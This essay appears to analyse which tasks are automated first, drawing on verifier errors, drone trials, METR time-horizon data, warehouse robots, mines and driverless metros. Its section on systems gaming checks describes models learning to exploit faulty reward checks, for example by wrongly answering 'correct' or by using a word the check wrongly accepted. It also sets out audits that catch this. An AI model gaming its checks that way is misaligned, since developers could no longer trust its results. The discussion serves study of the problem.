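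Firms automate a task when a machine is cheaper than a worker. They can afford to check it when the cost of checking is below a budget, which depends on how much safety is worth to them. This gives four zones:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

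Under the model, the price of measurable work will fall towards the cost of computing, however much training or prestige the work used to require, and people who do work that nobody can measure, or who accept liability for what machines produce, will earn more. Catalini and colleagues also use ease of checking to explain why the first popular AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a user can judge in seconds. But users checked these outputs themselves, so this is evidence about supervised use.

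These results depend on strong assumptions. The core model takes wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing as given. It also assumes that people gain the experience they need for checking only by doing measurable work or practising it, so automation gradually reduces the supply of good checkers.

The model only partly supports the claim that easily checked tasks are automated first. In its formulas, whether a firm automates a task depends on the cost of automation and the wage, while the cost of checking determines only whether the result is safe. Firms therefore also deploy machines in the runaway risk zone, especially if somebody else bears the harm. In the earlier example, an operator who had to pay only 100 of the 50,000 in harm would make 8 per task without a check and 6 with the better check. It would skip the check, and everyone else would bear nearly all of an average loss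 of 1,000 per task. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* that Catalini gave the 2010 "flash crash" in financial markets as an example of automated systems failing in ways people did not fully understand.

Liability might restore the expected order, in which easy-to-check uses arrive first. Catalini and colleagues argue that firms pay for expert checking where failure is expensive for them, as in healthcare, finance and defence. Under the model, hard-to-check uses should arrive late where the law makes operators pay for errors, and may arrive quite early where it doesn't.

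### When systems game the check

A system trained to pass a check may learn to do so without learning the task, contrary to what verifier's law assumes. In a simple example from *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model has to say whether a program is correct. If the model answers "buggy" and supplies an input on which the program fails, a test can confirm the answer. No test can confirm the answer "correct", because a program that passes every test may still have errors. If a buggy program passes all the available tests, a model that wrongly answers "correct" always gets the reward.

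The damage from a faulty check depends on the kind of error. In one experiment covered by Gupta and Joshi, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and the model's score on a mathematics test still rose from about 5% to 72%, against 76% with clean rewards. In another, the check wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound check. Random errors largely average out, but a model can learn to trigger a systematic one. Wei's condition that verdicts should track quality closely is therefore too weak, because a check that is right nearly all the time can still ruin a training run if the model can find the cases it gets wrong.

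Developers may not notice when a check accepts wrong answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the training record alone cannot reveal whether this is happening. Every answer a check accepts could be right, or some could be wrong. The model would receive the same rewards in either case, so the training records would be identical, and more data from the same check could not tell the two cases apart.

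Their remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers by a more reliable method. In their experiments, which included a language model, a correction based on such audits led to fewer accepted errors and more correct answers. An audit can also be quick. If 300 randomly chosen answers are all right, at most about 1% of the accepted answers are wrong, with 95% confidence. At ten minutes per answer, an expert could check the sample in 50 hours, while a full check would take 83 years. The audit must be repeated as the model changes.

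Developers can also examine a check before they train on it. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, found that an audit of the check, together with a short pilot run, predicted how models would exploit it. Given these replies, a modest version of verifier's law still holds, in which checks that take little effort speed up training as long as somebody occasionally runs a more demanding one.

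Using one AI system to check another costs even less, but the two may share blind spots. Three checks that each miss 10% of errors will together miss 0.1% if they are independent, but still 10% if they all miss the same errors. In that case, the high-stakes task in the earlier example would lose 94 each time, even if the three checks together cost only 4. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading AI judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

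### When the check misses what matters

A check can also be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), a study that trained AI agents to follow written policies, notes that a verifiable reward measures exactly whether an agent follows the stated rules, but not whether it does what their author intended. The study's automatic rules blocked some legitimate actions.

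The research organisation METR measured this gap in software in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human-written changes that the projects had accepted. Some of the rejected code didn't solve the problem or broke something else, and some was simply of poor quality.

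METR does not regard this as a fundamental limit on the models, which had only one attempt and no feedback, and it warns that newer models might do better. The study is stronger evidence about the tests than about the models. A forecaster who rates programming as easy to check because of unit tests is rating only the part of programming that unit tests cover. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write tests for one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works.

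Better checks can narrow the gap between tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are hard to check. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) presents an automatic check for AI agents that use a computer, a messier task than solving equations. The check agreed with human judges as often as they agreed with one another. It wrongly approved almost no failed attempts, while two earlier checks approved at least 45% and 22% of them. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that automatically writes checks for new tasks. On one benchmark, its checks erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions, while the official checks more often accepted wrong ones. When the stakes are high, an operator would usually rather reject a correct solution than accept a wrong one.

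*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) shows that when people disagree about the right answer to a question, no fixed check can match all of their judgements. Tasks that depend on such questions fail the first of Wei's conditions, and will continue to fail it unless people come to agree, even if checks improve.

### Permission to deploy

Even a well-trained system with good evidence that it works may need permission to operate. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes certification as an independent body's decision that a system complies with the rules, a judgement that is more legal than scientific. Regulators may also want to know why a system acted as it did. A check that records only speed gives the same result for a car that speeds because it has misread the limit and one that speeds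 to avoid a crash.

Another post in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* argues that acceptance depends on negligent driving and on whether the technology shifts risk from one group to another, as well as on the overall failure rate. For example, a city might still ban a fleet that halved total road deaths but doubled pedestrian deaths.

This obstacle is much smaller for software that needs no licence. A company can train a coding agent and deploy it the same week, while a robotaxi company with equally good training results may wait years for approval. Some of the lead coding agents have could therefore come from light regulation rather than from the easy training that verifier's law predicts.

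Kalra and Paddock suggest that regulators grant permission in stages, starting with pilot projects and revising the rules as evidence comes in. This helps most with uses that can start small and fail often enough for regulators to learn from the failures. A city can admit 20 robotaxis to a few streets and withdraw them after a bad month. By contrast, an automated system for detecting a nuclear attack could run for decades without a real attack to test it.

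## Experiments that change the surroundings and keep the system

Researchers can test the theory by flying the same drone through two forests with different tree densities and counting the crashes. Comparing mine trucks with robotaxis can't isolate the effect of the surroundings, because the vehicles also differ in their sensors, software, owners and budgets. Software agents are harder to test because researchers can't vary the surroundings of an office job as directly. They can instead rate tasks by how messy they are and check whether agents fail more often on the messier ones.

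### Two forests at two speeds

In *Field evaluation and optimization of a lightweight autonomous lidar-based UAV system* (2025), Karhunen, Hakala and colleagues report a well-controlled test in Helsinki. They flew a 1.9 kg drone through two spruce forests, one with about 1,040 trees per hectare and the other with about 2,220. The drone carried a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and had to reach a point about 60 m straight ahead. It made 15 flights in each forest at each of two target speeds.

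| Forest | Successes at 1 m/s | Successes at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Medium (1,040 trees per hectare) | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Difficult (2,220 trees per hectare) | 15 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

The paper's abstract swaps two of these figures, but its detailed results are consistent.

Doubling the speed made no difference in the medium forest, and doubling the density did no harm at the lower speed. Doing both cut the success rate to a third. At the lower speed, all 15 flights succeeded in the denser forest, three more than in the medium forest, but a gap that small could easily be luck and doesn't mean the denser forest was easier. The fall from 15 successes to 5 when the speed doubled in the denser forest is far too large to be luck.

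The critical-speed theorem gives some reason to expect this pattern, since its speed limit falls in proportion to density. But the theorem assumes perfect knowledge of every tree, and this drone had to discover trees as it went. At 2 m/s it had less time to react to trees hidden behind others, and it made more emergency stops.

Five of the ten failures in the bottom right cell happened because the propellers blew dead leaves into the air and the software treated them as obstacles. A tree count would not predict these failures. The leaves also weaken the comparison between speeds, because they were dry during the fast flights in the difficult forest and moist during the slow ones. But they can't explain the whole difference, since excluding the five leaf failures still leaves only five successes in ten fast flights.

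The drone's software mattered as much as the forest. Karhunen and colleagues first flew the drone with openly available software, which succeeded on 10 of 15 flights in the medium forest and 6 of 15 in the difficult one, both at 1 m/s. At 2 m/s, all three flights in the medium forest failed, and the team stopped to protect the hardware. The old planner always chose the shortest route, so it kept switching routes and the drone zigzagged on the spot, once for about six minutes. The most important improvement made the planner favour routes close to the one it had already chosen. After that, the denser forest was no longer a handicap at 1 m/s.

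A difference in results between two environments can therefore disappear with the next version of the software. This still fits the claim that a domain's structure shapes which uses arrive first, because the old software came closer to working in the easier forest.

Success rates can also leave out some of the difficulty. In *Towards autonomous photogrammetric forest inventory using a lightweight under-canopy robotic drone* (2025), another drone completed all seven flights in a medium forest and eight of nine in a difficult one. Five of the flights in the medium forest were smooth, but none in the difficult forest were. The drone detected thin, dry spruce branches too late and had to make emergency stops. Thin branches also caused trouble in *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests* (2025), where a drone completed 12 of 15 flights through a "very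 difficult" forest at 1 m/s.

### Faster flight and moving obstacles

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar interaction between speed and clutter indoors. They set up four environments with increasing clutter and flew a drone through each one ten times per speed, at 3, 5 and 7 m/s. It completed every flight in the two easier environments. At 7 m/s, it failed once in the third environment and twice in the hardest, where it also failed once at 5 m/s.

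Ten flights per setting is a small sample, and the team used networks trained for each target speed, so they held the system only roughly fixed. Their simulations are stronger evidence, with 160 trials at each speed in 16 scenes that the drone had not seen in training:

| Target speed | Zhang and colleagues' system | A conventional planner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 97% | 71% |
| 5 m/s | 96% | 0.6% |
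| 7 m/s | 74% | 0% |
| 9 m/s | 57% | 0% |

Flying more slowly did not always help. In a separate set of simulated scenes, the system succeeded on 89% of trials at 3 m/s and 100% at 5 m/s. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the slow drone spent longer near awkward obstacles and got stuck in dead ends.

The system had trained only among stationary obstacles. When the researchers added dense moving obstacles to the simulation, it succeeded in 64 of 100 trials, and most failures involved objects that approached from outside the camera's view. It succeeded in all ten real flights against an obstacle moving at 0.5 m/s, which is slower than walking pace.

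*Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (2026) covers a wider range of speeds, from 2 to 11 m/s, among 100, 200 or 300 obstacles. The success rate stayed at around 94% or higher in most settings. The worst results again came from high speed and dense clutter together, with a noticeable drop above 8 m/s among 300 obstacles.

Speed can also cause failures in sparse surroundings if the sensor is weak. *Saranga* (2026) describes a palm-sized drone that navigates by ultrasound. With the same three obstacles each time, the drone succeeded on 100% of flights at 1 m/s, 82% at 1.5 m/s and 73% at 2 m/s.

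Average density can also be misleading. In *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026), a drone using the same network in three arenas reached its goal on 5 of 5, 5 of 6 and 4 of 6 flights. The densest arena had some open areas, but both crashes there happened in cluttered pockets.

Published results probably make drones look more reliable than they are. Karhunen and colleagues reviewed 15 earlier studies of drones meant for forests and similar places, and only four gave a success rate for flights in a real forest. Several described a single successful flight.

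### Racing on a known course

Racing drones fly more than ten times as fast as the Helsinki drone, but on largely predictable courses. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) traces their progress. Top speeds in a series of academic races rose from 0.6 m/s in 2016 to 2.5 m/s in 2019. In 2022 a drone called Swift beat champion pilots on an indoor track at up to about 22 m/s, using training data from a motion-capture system. The drone described in the paper reached 28 m/s in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 and beat three human world champions, using only one camera and motion sensors.

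The drone had a map of the track's 11 gates. Teams could also practise on the official track, typically for 30 to 60 minutes a day over ten days, according to *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025).

A map reduces the demands on sensors. On one of the Delft team's flights, electrical interference corrupted 75% of the camera images. The drone flew more than 25 m without a valid image and passed through one gate before it crashed into the next. A drone that flew that far without a valid image in an unmapped forest would very likely crash.

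The multi-drone race in Abu Dhabi kept the same Delft system and the same gate positions, but four drones flew at once. The Delft drone could not detect other drones, and it crashed into one that it was about to lap. This was a single race, but it shows that a system can outfly champions on an empty course and still lack a skill it needs when a few other drones are present. Bahnam and colleagues also note that their vision software relies on the gates being rectangular, while human pilots adapt to other shapes without training.

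Even on a known course, the fastest drones crash often. The team's most reliable controller succeeded on 88% of its 43 flights. A faster one, which won the time trial, succeeded on five of seven. The official results of the human-versus-AI tournament list no finishing time for the drone's three human opponents, or for the drone in the final, which suggests that crashes decided much of the tournament.

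People have won since then. *On Your Own* (2025) reports that a human pilot lapped a course without external tracking equipment in 5.04 seconds, while the autonomous drone took 5.60. Minchan Kim beat a different team's AI drone over nine races on a course he knew by heart (Dajani, 2026, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*). With the score at four wins each, the drone clipped a gate and failed to recover (DroneDJ, 2026). Both sides knew these courses well, so we can't tell from these results how much of the drones' speed depends on familiarity.

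### Messiness in software tasks

METR measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length means the time that skilled people need. An agent's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimated it from 170 software and research tasks. For each agent they fitted the curve

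P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where *t* is the task's length, *h* is the agent's time horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a typical β of 0.6, an agent with a one-hour horizon completes about 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

Length is only part of what makes a task hard. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

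To find out what else matters, Kwa and colleagues scored all but the shortest tasks from 0 to 16 for "messiness". Two contractors and a researcher marked each of 16 factors as present or absent. One factor was whether the task used up something irreplaceable, such as a fixed number of guesses. Another was whether a fairly weak human worker would have more than a 20% chance of making an irreversible mistake in the first half of the work. Others included novelty, real-time coordination and surroundings that change during the task. Several of these factors resemble properties that make physical environments hard.

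Each extra point of messiness lowered an agent's success rate by about 8 percentage points, after allowing for the task's length. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, so the predicted success rate for a task that scores 8 is about 39 percentage points lower than for an average task. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in success that length did not. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, above the range they tested.

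Agents improved just as fast on messy tasks as on clean ones. On tasks of less than an hour, their success rate rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. At that pace, one extra point of messiness corresponds very roughly to six months of progress. Messiness delayed success on these tasks without preventing it, as one would expect if autonomous uses arrive earlier in easier environments.

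This evidence is weaker than the drone tests in one respect. Karhunen and colleagues gave one drone the same job in two forests, whereas the messy and clean software tasks were different jobs that may also have differed in ways nobody rated. Kwa and colleagues also chose factors they expected to trouble the models of the time. They warn that this may exaggerate the effect, and that the scores may be less useful for much later models.

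The more detailed observations fit the idea that ease of checking matters. Agents had trouble when they had no easy way to test whether their solution worked. In two of the tasks that were hardest for their length, agents had to work out a hidden function when each piece of information about it was hard to get.

Kwa and colleagues also tested the effect of familiarity on a small set of repairs to METR's own software. On four jobs, contractors who did not know the code took about 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents' success rates roughly matched what the contractors' times would predict and were lower than the maintainers' times would predict. One job took a maintainer less than five minutes, but the models failed at it in all 30 attempts. Unfamiliar surroundings can therefore make a short task long, for people as well as for agents.

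### The gap between software and computer use

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) extended the comparison to nine existing benchmarks. Where only a model's overall score was public, METR assumed a β of 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score.

The best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, mathematics contests and science questions, and those horizons were doubling every two to six months. In visual computer use, where an agent looks at a screen and clicks as a person would, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind. This matches the gap in horizons, because a factor of 40 to 100 is between five and seven doublings, or about two years at four months each.

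Inaccurate mouse clicks explain part of the gap. OSWorld, which introduced a computer-use benchmark, reports that they were involved in about 75% of failures. But agents also did badly on WebArena, a benchmark that gives them the underlying structure of web pages, so clicking is probably not the whole explanation.

Those levels date from early 2025, and software horizons have since grown much longer. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. Anthropic released that model in November 2025. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were no longer reliable with its tasks.

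METR's newer measurements mainly cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they don't show whether computer use has caught up with software. If the lag stayed at two years, computer use in December 2026 would be about where software was in December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes. To close the gap, computer use would have had to improve much faster than software. A high score on a benchmark of short computer-use tasks wouldn't be enough to show that the gap had closed, because the agent might still fail at long ones.

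Tesla's driver assistance improved more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. Over five years, that is an eightfold improvement, compared with about 33,000-fold for doubling every four months. Clutter on the roads could explain the difference, but so could the slowness of testing on real roads or decisions specific to Tesla. METR also measured Tesla differently, using the time between failures, so the growth rates are only loosely comparable.

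The amount of material a model has to search through is a poor measure of a task's difficulty if the number of steps stays the same. METR found that the length of a video had little effect on whether a model could answer questions about it. For example, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 82% on videos shorter than two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes.

AI was far less capable at physical chores than at software tasks. METR gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. That figure can't show how much harder the chore is in a cluttered kitchen than in a tidy one, or in a stranger's home than in a familiar laboratory. Measuring that would require testing the same robot on the same chore in each place, as was done with the Helsinki drone in its two forests.

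The benchmarks in the comparison share the bias Wei noted towards easily checked tasks. METR expects real tasks to be harder, but doesn't know whether progress on them lags by a fixed amount of time or happens at a slower rate. The benchmarks also leave out most of the skills needed in management and nursing, which METR describes as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

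### From test results to regular use

Better performance in a test leads to deployment only if it makes the system more useful than the alternatives. Karhunen and colleagues compare their drone with a person surveying a forest on foot, who walks at 1 to 1.5 m/s and almost always completes the job. In the difficult forest, the drone averaged 0.66 m/s on its reliable setting, which is slower than walking. On its faster setting, it reached 1.06 m/s but failed two times out of three. In the medium forest, the drone matched a walker's pace on the faster setting, at 1.35 m/s, and succeeded 80% of the time.

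An 80% success rate is still low for regular use. If a survey requires ten such flights and their outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is about 11%. Even the perfect score in the difficult forest shows only that the failure rate there was below about 18%, with 95% confidence.

Time horizons have the same limitation, because they describe tasks on which an agent fails half the time. METR points out that some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is above 98%, especially when errors matter and are hard to spot. It estimates that measuring a horizon at 99% reliability would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths, far more than its tests contain.

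Customers also differ in how much failure they will accept. A racing team can win with a drone that crashes on one flight in nine, but a parcel company with that crash rate would soon lose its whole fleet.

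## The record in factories, warehouses, mines and railways

Industrial sites have used machines to pick up and move goods for more than 60 years, so we can compare similar jobs in different surroundings. The first industrial robot, Unimate, started work in 1961 at a General Motors plant in New Jersey, where it lifted hot castings out of a machine. It replayed stored movements and could not sense its surroundings. This was enough because the castings always came out in the same place and people kept out of its reach.

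Factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Many of these robots are not autonomous. The federation, a trade body, uses an international definition under which a robot must be reprogrammable and move in at least three axes, but need not sense anything (International Federation of Robotics, 2026). A fenced arm that repeats one weld all day adapts little, if at all. Robots came first to the easiest surroundings partly because the work there required hardly any autonomy.

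The table gives approximate dates for harder surroundings.

| Surroundings | Job | What the machine has to deal with | Regular use began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced factory cell | Repeats a fixed movement | Parts in the same place every time | 1961 |
| Automated container terminal | Carries containers | Marked ground without pedestrians | 1993 (Rotterdam) |
| Closed warehouse floor | Carries shelves to workers | Marked floor, authorised staff only | Mid-2000s |
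| Parcel conveyor | Sorts parcels | A loose heap of labelled parcels | About 2021 |
| Open warehouse floor | Carries carts | People and vehicles nearby | About 2022 |
| Crowded storage bins | Stores and picks products | Items that touch, bend and hide one another | 2024–25, at a few sites |

This order fits the claim, but anyone who ranks these surroundings today already knows which machines came first, and that may influence the ranking. Amazon's warehouses are a fairer comparison because the last four jobs in the table are all done there. The company, labour market and law are much the same for each job, and dropping a parcel or a single item does little harm. Differences in these factors therefore can't explain why Amazon's robots carried shelves years before they filled them.

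Amazon entered robotics in 2012 by buying Kiva Systems, whose robots drive under a shelving unit, lift it and bring it to a worker. Amazon says it deployed its millionth robot in 2025 and had robots at more than 300 sites. The shelf-carrying robots find their position by reading markers on the floor and work in areas that only authorised specialists may enter. Amazon describes Proteus, which moves carts, as its first mobile robot to navigate freely around employees, but even Proteus began in the loading-dock areas. *The Box Does Half the Picking*, from the newsletter atomsfrontier (2026), reports that an upgraded version, due in European warehouses in 2027, can work anywhere in a building.

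Sales by other companies follow the same pattern. Of almost 250,000 professional service robots sold worldwide in 2025, 117,000 were for transport and logistics. The International Federation of Robotics named indoor transport away from public traffic as the most important use for these robots in the previous year's figures.

### Parcels and crowded bins

Picking up objects took longer to automate than carrying them. Amazon's Robin arm takes parcels from a pile and places them on mobile robots for sorting. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reports that by then Robin had handled more than 2 billion parcels and could process up to 6 million a day. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023) notes that picking from cluttered piles had only recently become reliable enough for large-scale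 use with little human help. The analysis site BTW Media cites a 98% success rate over more than 200 million parcels.

Individual products are harder to handle. Amazon stores many of them in fabric pods, which are tall shelving units with elastic bands across the front of each compartment. A compartment is about a foot square and holds up to ten items on average. In Amazon's 2017 robotics contest, the winning team's robot succeeded on 72% of its grasps and took about 30 seconds per attempt, with only 32 items to choose from. A real warehouse has millions of products, and new ones arrive all the time.

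Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025), in *Stow*, analysed 100,000 attempts by an Amazon robot to put items into these pods. The robot succeeded 86% of the time overall, but much less often when it first had to push other items aside.

| Result | Item goes into free space | Robot pushes items aside first |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 90.7% | 66.7% |
| Item not stored, but kept safely for another try | 5.7% | 23.7% |
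| Item dropped, damaged or badly placed | 3.6% | 9.7% |
| Average time when successful | 10.9 seconds | 13.7 seconds |

The same robot did both jobs in the same building, so clutter probably explains much of the gap. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, though, because the software chose when to push and usually did so only after it had used up the free space.

The robot was nearly as fast as a person, handling 224 items an hour against 243. But at its overall error rate, it would drop, damage or misplace an item about every five minutes. Hudson and colleagues point out that a failed attempt only wastes time, while a person has to deal with a dropped or damaged item. A person also inspects the incoming items and feeds three robots, so this robot only partly met the standard of unsupervised service.

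Taking a particular product out of a pod poses a similar problem. *Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, reports a success rate above 90% in a six-month trial, counting only the items the robot tried to pick. BTW Media reports that from January to March 2025 the robot received 6,561 requests, attempted 5,157 and completed 4,690, or 71.5% of those it received. Software had already sent the hardest requests to people. The system is designed for at most 80% of customer requests, so at that rate it would complete no more than about 57% of all requests.

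Amazon has concentrated its Vulcan robots where they are most useful, on the top and bottom rows of the pods, which people have to climb a stepladder or crouch to reach. The trial in Spokane, Washington, grew from six robots to 30 (Leonida, 2025, *Amazon’s Vulcan Robot is Set to Revolutionize Order Fulfillment*). GeekWire reports that about 1.2 million people still worked in Amazon's warehouses when the company's millionth robot arrived.

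An announcement is weak evidence that an autonomous use has arrived. In October 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) described an Amazon system with several arms that could handle about 75% of item types and had gone from concept to production in just over a year. By February 2026, Amazon had stopped using it.

### Humanoids and homes

The first industrial jobs for humanoid robots were in very orderly places and were closer to Unimate's work than to housework, although robots built for places designed for people should in principle depend less on a site's layout. From 2024, Agility Robotics' Digit moved plastic boxes at a warehouse in Georgia, in a work area closed to people. Figure's robot spent about 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where it placed sheet-metal parts in a fixture for welding. Figure reported in late 2025 that the robot had loaded more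 than 90,000 parts.

Homes are a counterexample. They are cluttered, and no two have the same layout, yet robot vacuum cleaners went on sale in the early 2000s, about two decades before Amazon's robots moved freely among its staff. This is partly because the robots' mistakes do little harm and they never have to grasp anything. A light, slow machine can bump into a chair leg without doing damage, and it can clean a missed patch of carpet the next day.

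Home robots that pick things up are far behind robot vacuum cleaners. When 1X opened orders for its Neo humanoid in October 2025, it planned for remote human operators to guide the robot through chores it had not yet learned. Both kinds of robot face the same clutter, so the gap of more than 20 years between them comes from the task and the stakes. A forecaster who considered only the surroundings would have expected both to arrive late.

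### How driverless mines work

A driverless haul truck relies on a map and a central computer for most of what a human driver would have to see. Surveyors map the roads and the loading and dumping areas, and update the map as digging changes the pit. The truck finds its position by satellite. The computer gives it a route and reserves the stretch of road ahead, which no other driverless truck may enter until the first has passed. Manned vehicles carry transmitters, so the computer can track them too and slow or stop a truck whose path might cross theirs. Each truck also has radar or laser sensors to detect unexpected obstacles such as fallen rock, and it stops if it loses radio contact for long.

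This arrangement makes sensing much easier. A loaded truck travelling at 60 km/h that reacts in half a second and brakes at 2 m/s² needs about 78 m to stop. On an ordinary road, its sensors would have to recognise every vehicle at that distance. In the mine, the traffic system tracks the vehicles, so the sensors mainly have to detect objects that should not be there. Road crews also clear spilled rock, which leaves fewer of those objects to detect.

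The system works only if nobody enters unannounced. A supplier of cleaning robots told S&P Global (2023) that mines had to restrict production to let people into autonomous pits to clean solar panels. Those panels power the communication towers that the trucks depend on, and BHP had been sending skilled staff to wash them every two or three days. The supplier was promoting its own product, but the problem is real. Once a company has closed a site to people so that a machine can work there, each job there that still needs a person becomes more expensive.

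The number of trucks has grown quickly. The table combines figures from Mining Technology for 2024 and 2025 with those in GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026).

| Autonomous haul trucks | July 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 562 | 2,090 | 3,843 |
| Rest of the world | 1,518 | 1,742 | 1,841 |
| Total | 2,080 | 3,832 | 5,684 |

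GlobalData's count includes trucks that are equipped for autonomy but may still have drivers, so fewer operate unsupervised. China accounted for about 95% of the increase in the second year, while the rest of the world added 99 trucks. Mining Technology's 2025 forecast of nearly 5,000 trucks by the end of 2030 was out of date within about a year.

Mines also show that autonomy can spread slowly even in an easy domain. The first driverless trucks entered service in 2008. In *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites*, Robarts (2025) reports that by 2020 less than 1% of the main types of mobile mining equipment was autonomous, ready for autonomy or remotely operated, and that by November 2025 the share was still only 4.2%. Robarts blames high capital costs, poor connectivity, the difficulty of integrating older systems and uncertain returns, especially at smaller mines.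 Miners typically report productivity gains of 10% to 30%, which would matter a great deal at a large mine but might not repay the investment at a small one.

### Remaking the surroundings

The mine operators did what the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2013) calls "enveloping", which means adapting surroundings to a machine's limited abilities. The term comes from robotics, where an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. A dishwasher comes with its envelope, a closed box with racks that hold the plates in place, while a car factory builds the envelope around its robots. Floridi argues in the Financial Times' *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines* that machines are replacing people in more tasks because we are making the world friendlier to them, not because they deal with it intelligently.

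Amazon has tried to deal with crowded bins in two ways. Its Vulcan robots use force sensors to work in fabric pods. Its newer Sequoia storage system puts products in rigid, open-topped plastic boxes, and an arm called Sparrow can locate them with a camera and lift them with suction cups. atomsfrontier argues that the box removes much of the difficulty that Vulcan's sense of touch was meant to overcome. We can't tell how much the box helps, because Amazon has said how many different products Sparrow can handle but not how often it succeeds.

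Enveloping weakens the simplest form of the claim. Before conversion, a mine has mixed traffic, unmarked junctions and drivers who improvise. If it were rated for structure at that stage, it might not score much higher than a quiet public road.

But enveloping also explains why the claim often holds. Companies automate first where they can make the surroundings easy for machines at a reasonable cost, which depends on features a forecaster can observe beforehand. One is control of the site. A mining company can close a road to everyone else, whereas a taxi company cannot ban cyclists from a city centre. Another is scale, because much of the cost is fixed. Suppose mapping, a radio network and a control room cost $20 million, and each truck costs $1 million to convert and saves $1 million a year. A mine with 50 trucks recovers its money in about 17 months, while one with five trucks takes five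 years. The real figures will differ, but they probably follow this pattern. Robarts reports that almost 300 mines have autonomous or remotely operated equipment, and that ten of them have 30% of the machines.

The envelope also takes labour to maintain. BTW Media describes a 2019 MIT project with Amazon on fallen products, spills, broken-down robots and dirty floor markers. Staff may have to close a much larger area to reach one stopped robot, which blocks busy lanes and leaves workers elsewhere waiting. Forecasters should count this labour, since the robots need it every day.

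Enclosure can also make assurance easier. *AI and the path to envelopment* argues that society should confine opaque AI systems to physical or virtual "microenvironments" instead of requiring them to be transparent. The enclosure's designers still have to know the system's training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries, but most of these are fairly easy to state for a haul truck.

### Why many trains still have drivers

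A metro line already has most of an envelope. Trains can't leave the track, the tunnel keeps out other traffic, and signals reserve the line ahead of each train. Trains on London's Victoria line have driven themselves between stations since 1968, with an operator in the cab to close the doors and start the train. Kobe in Japan opened a driverless line in 1981, and Lille in France followed in 1983. Yet most Paris metro lines and all London Underground lines still had drivers in the mid-2020s.

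The platform edge explains part of this. People fall onto the track, get caught in doors and sometimes have to leave a stopped train in a tunnel. New lines can have platform doors and escape walkways from the start, but these are expensive to add later. Nuremberg and Vancouver instead use sensors that detect people on the track.

In Paris, the effect of retrofitting can be separated from that of law and labour relations, because one operator runs both old and new lines under the same national law. Line 14 opened without drivers in 1998. Line 1, which dates from 1900, became fully driverless only at the end of 2012, after workers had fitted platform doors along the whole line. Line 4 followed in 2023. The technology was already available, so most of the delay came from the cost and disruption of converting a busy railway. London's deep tunnels are harder to convert because many are too narrow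 for a walkway. An internal Transport for London estimate, reported in 2020, put the cost of converting the network at about £7 billion.

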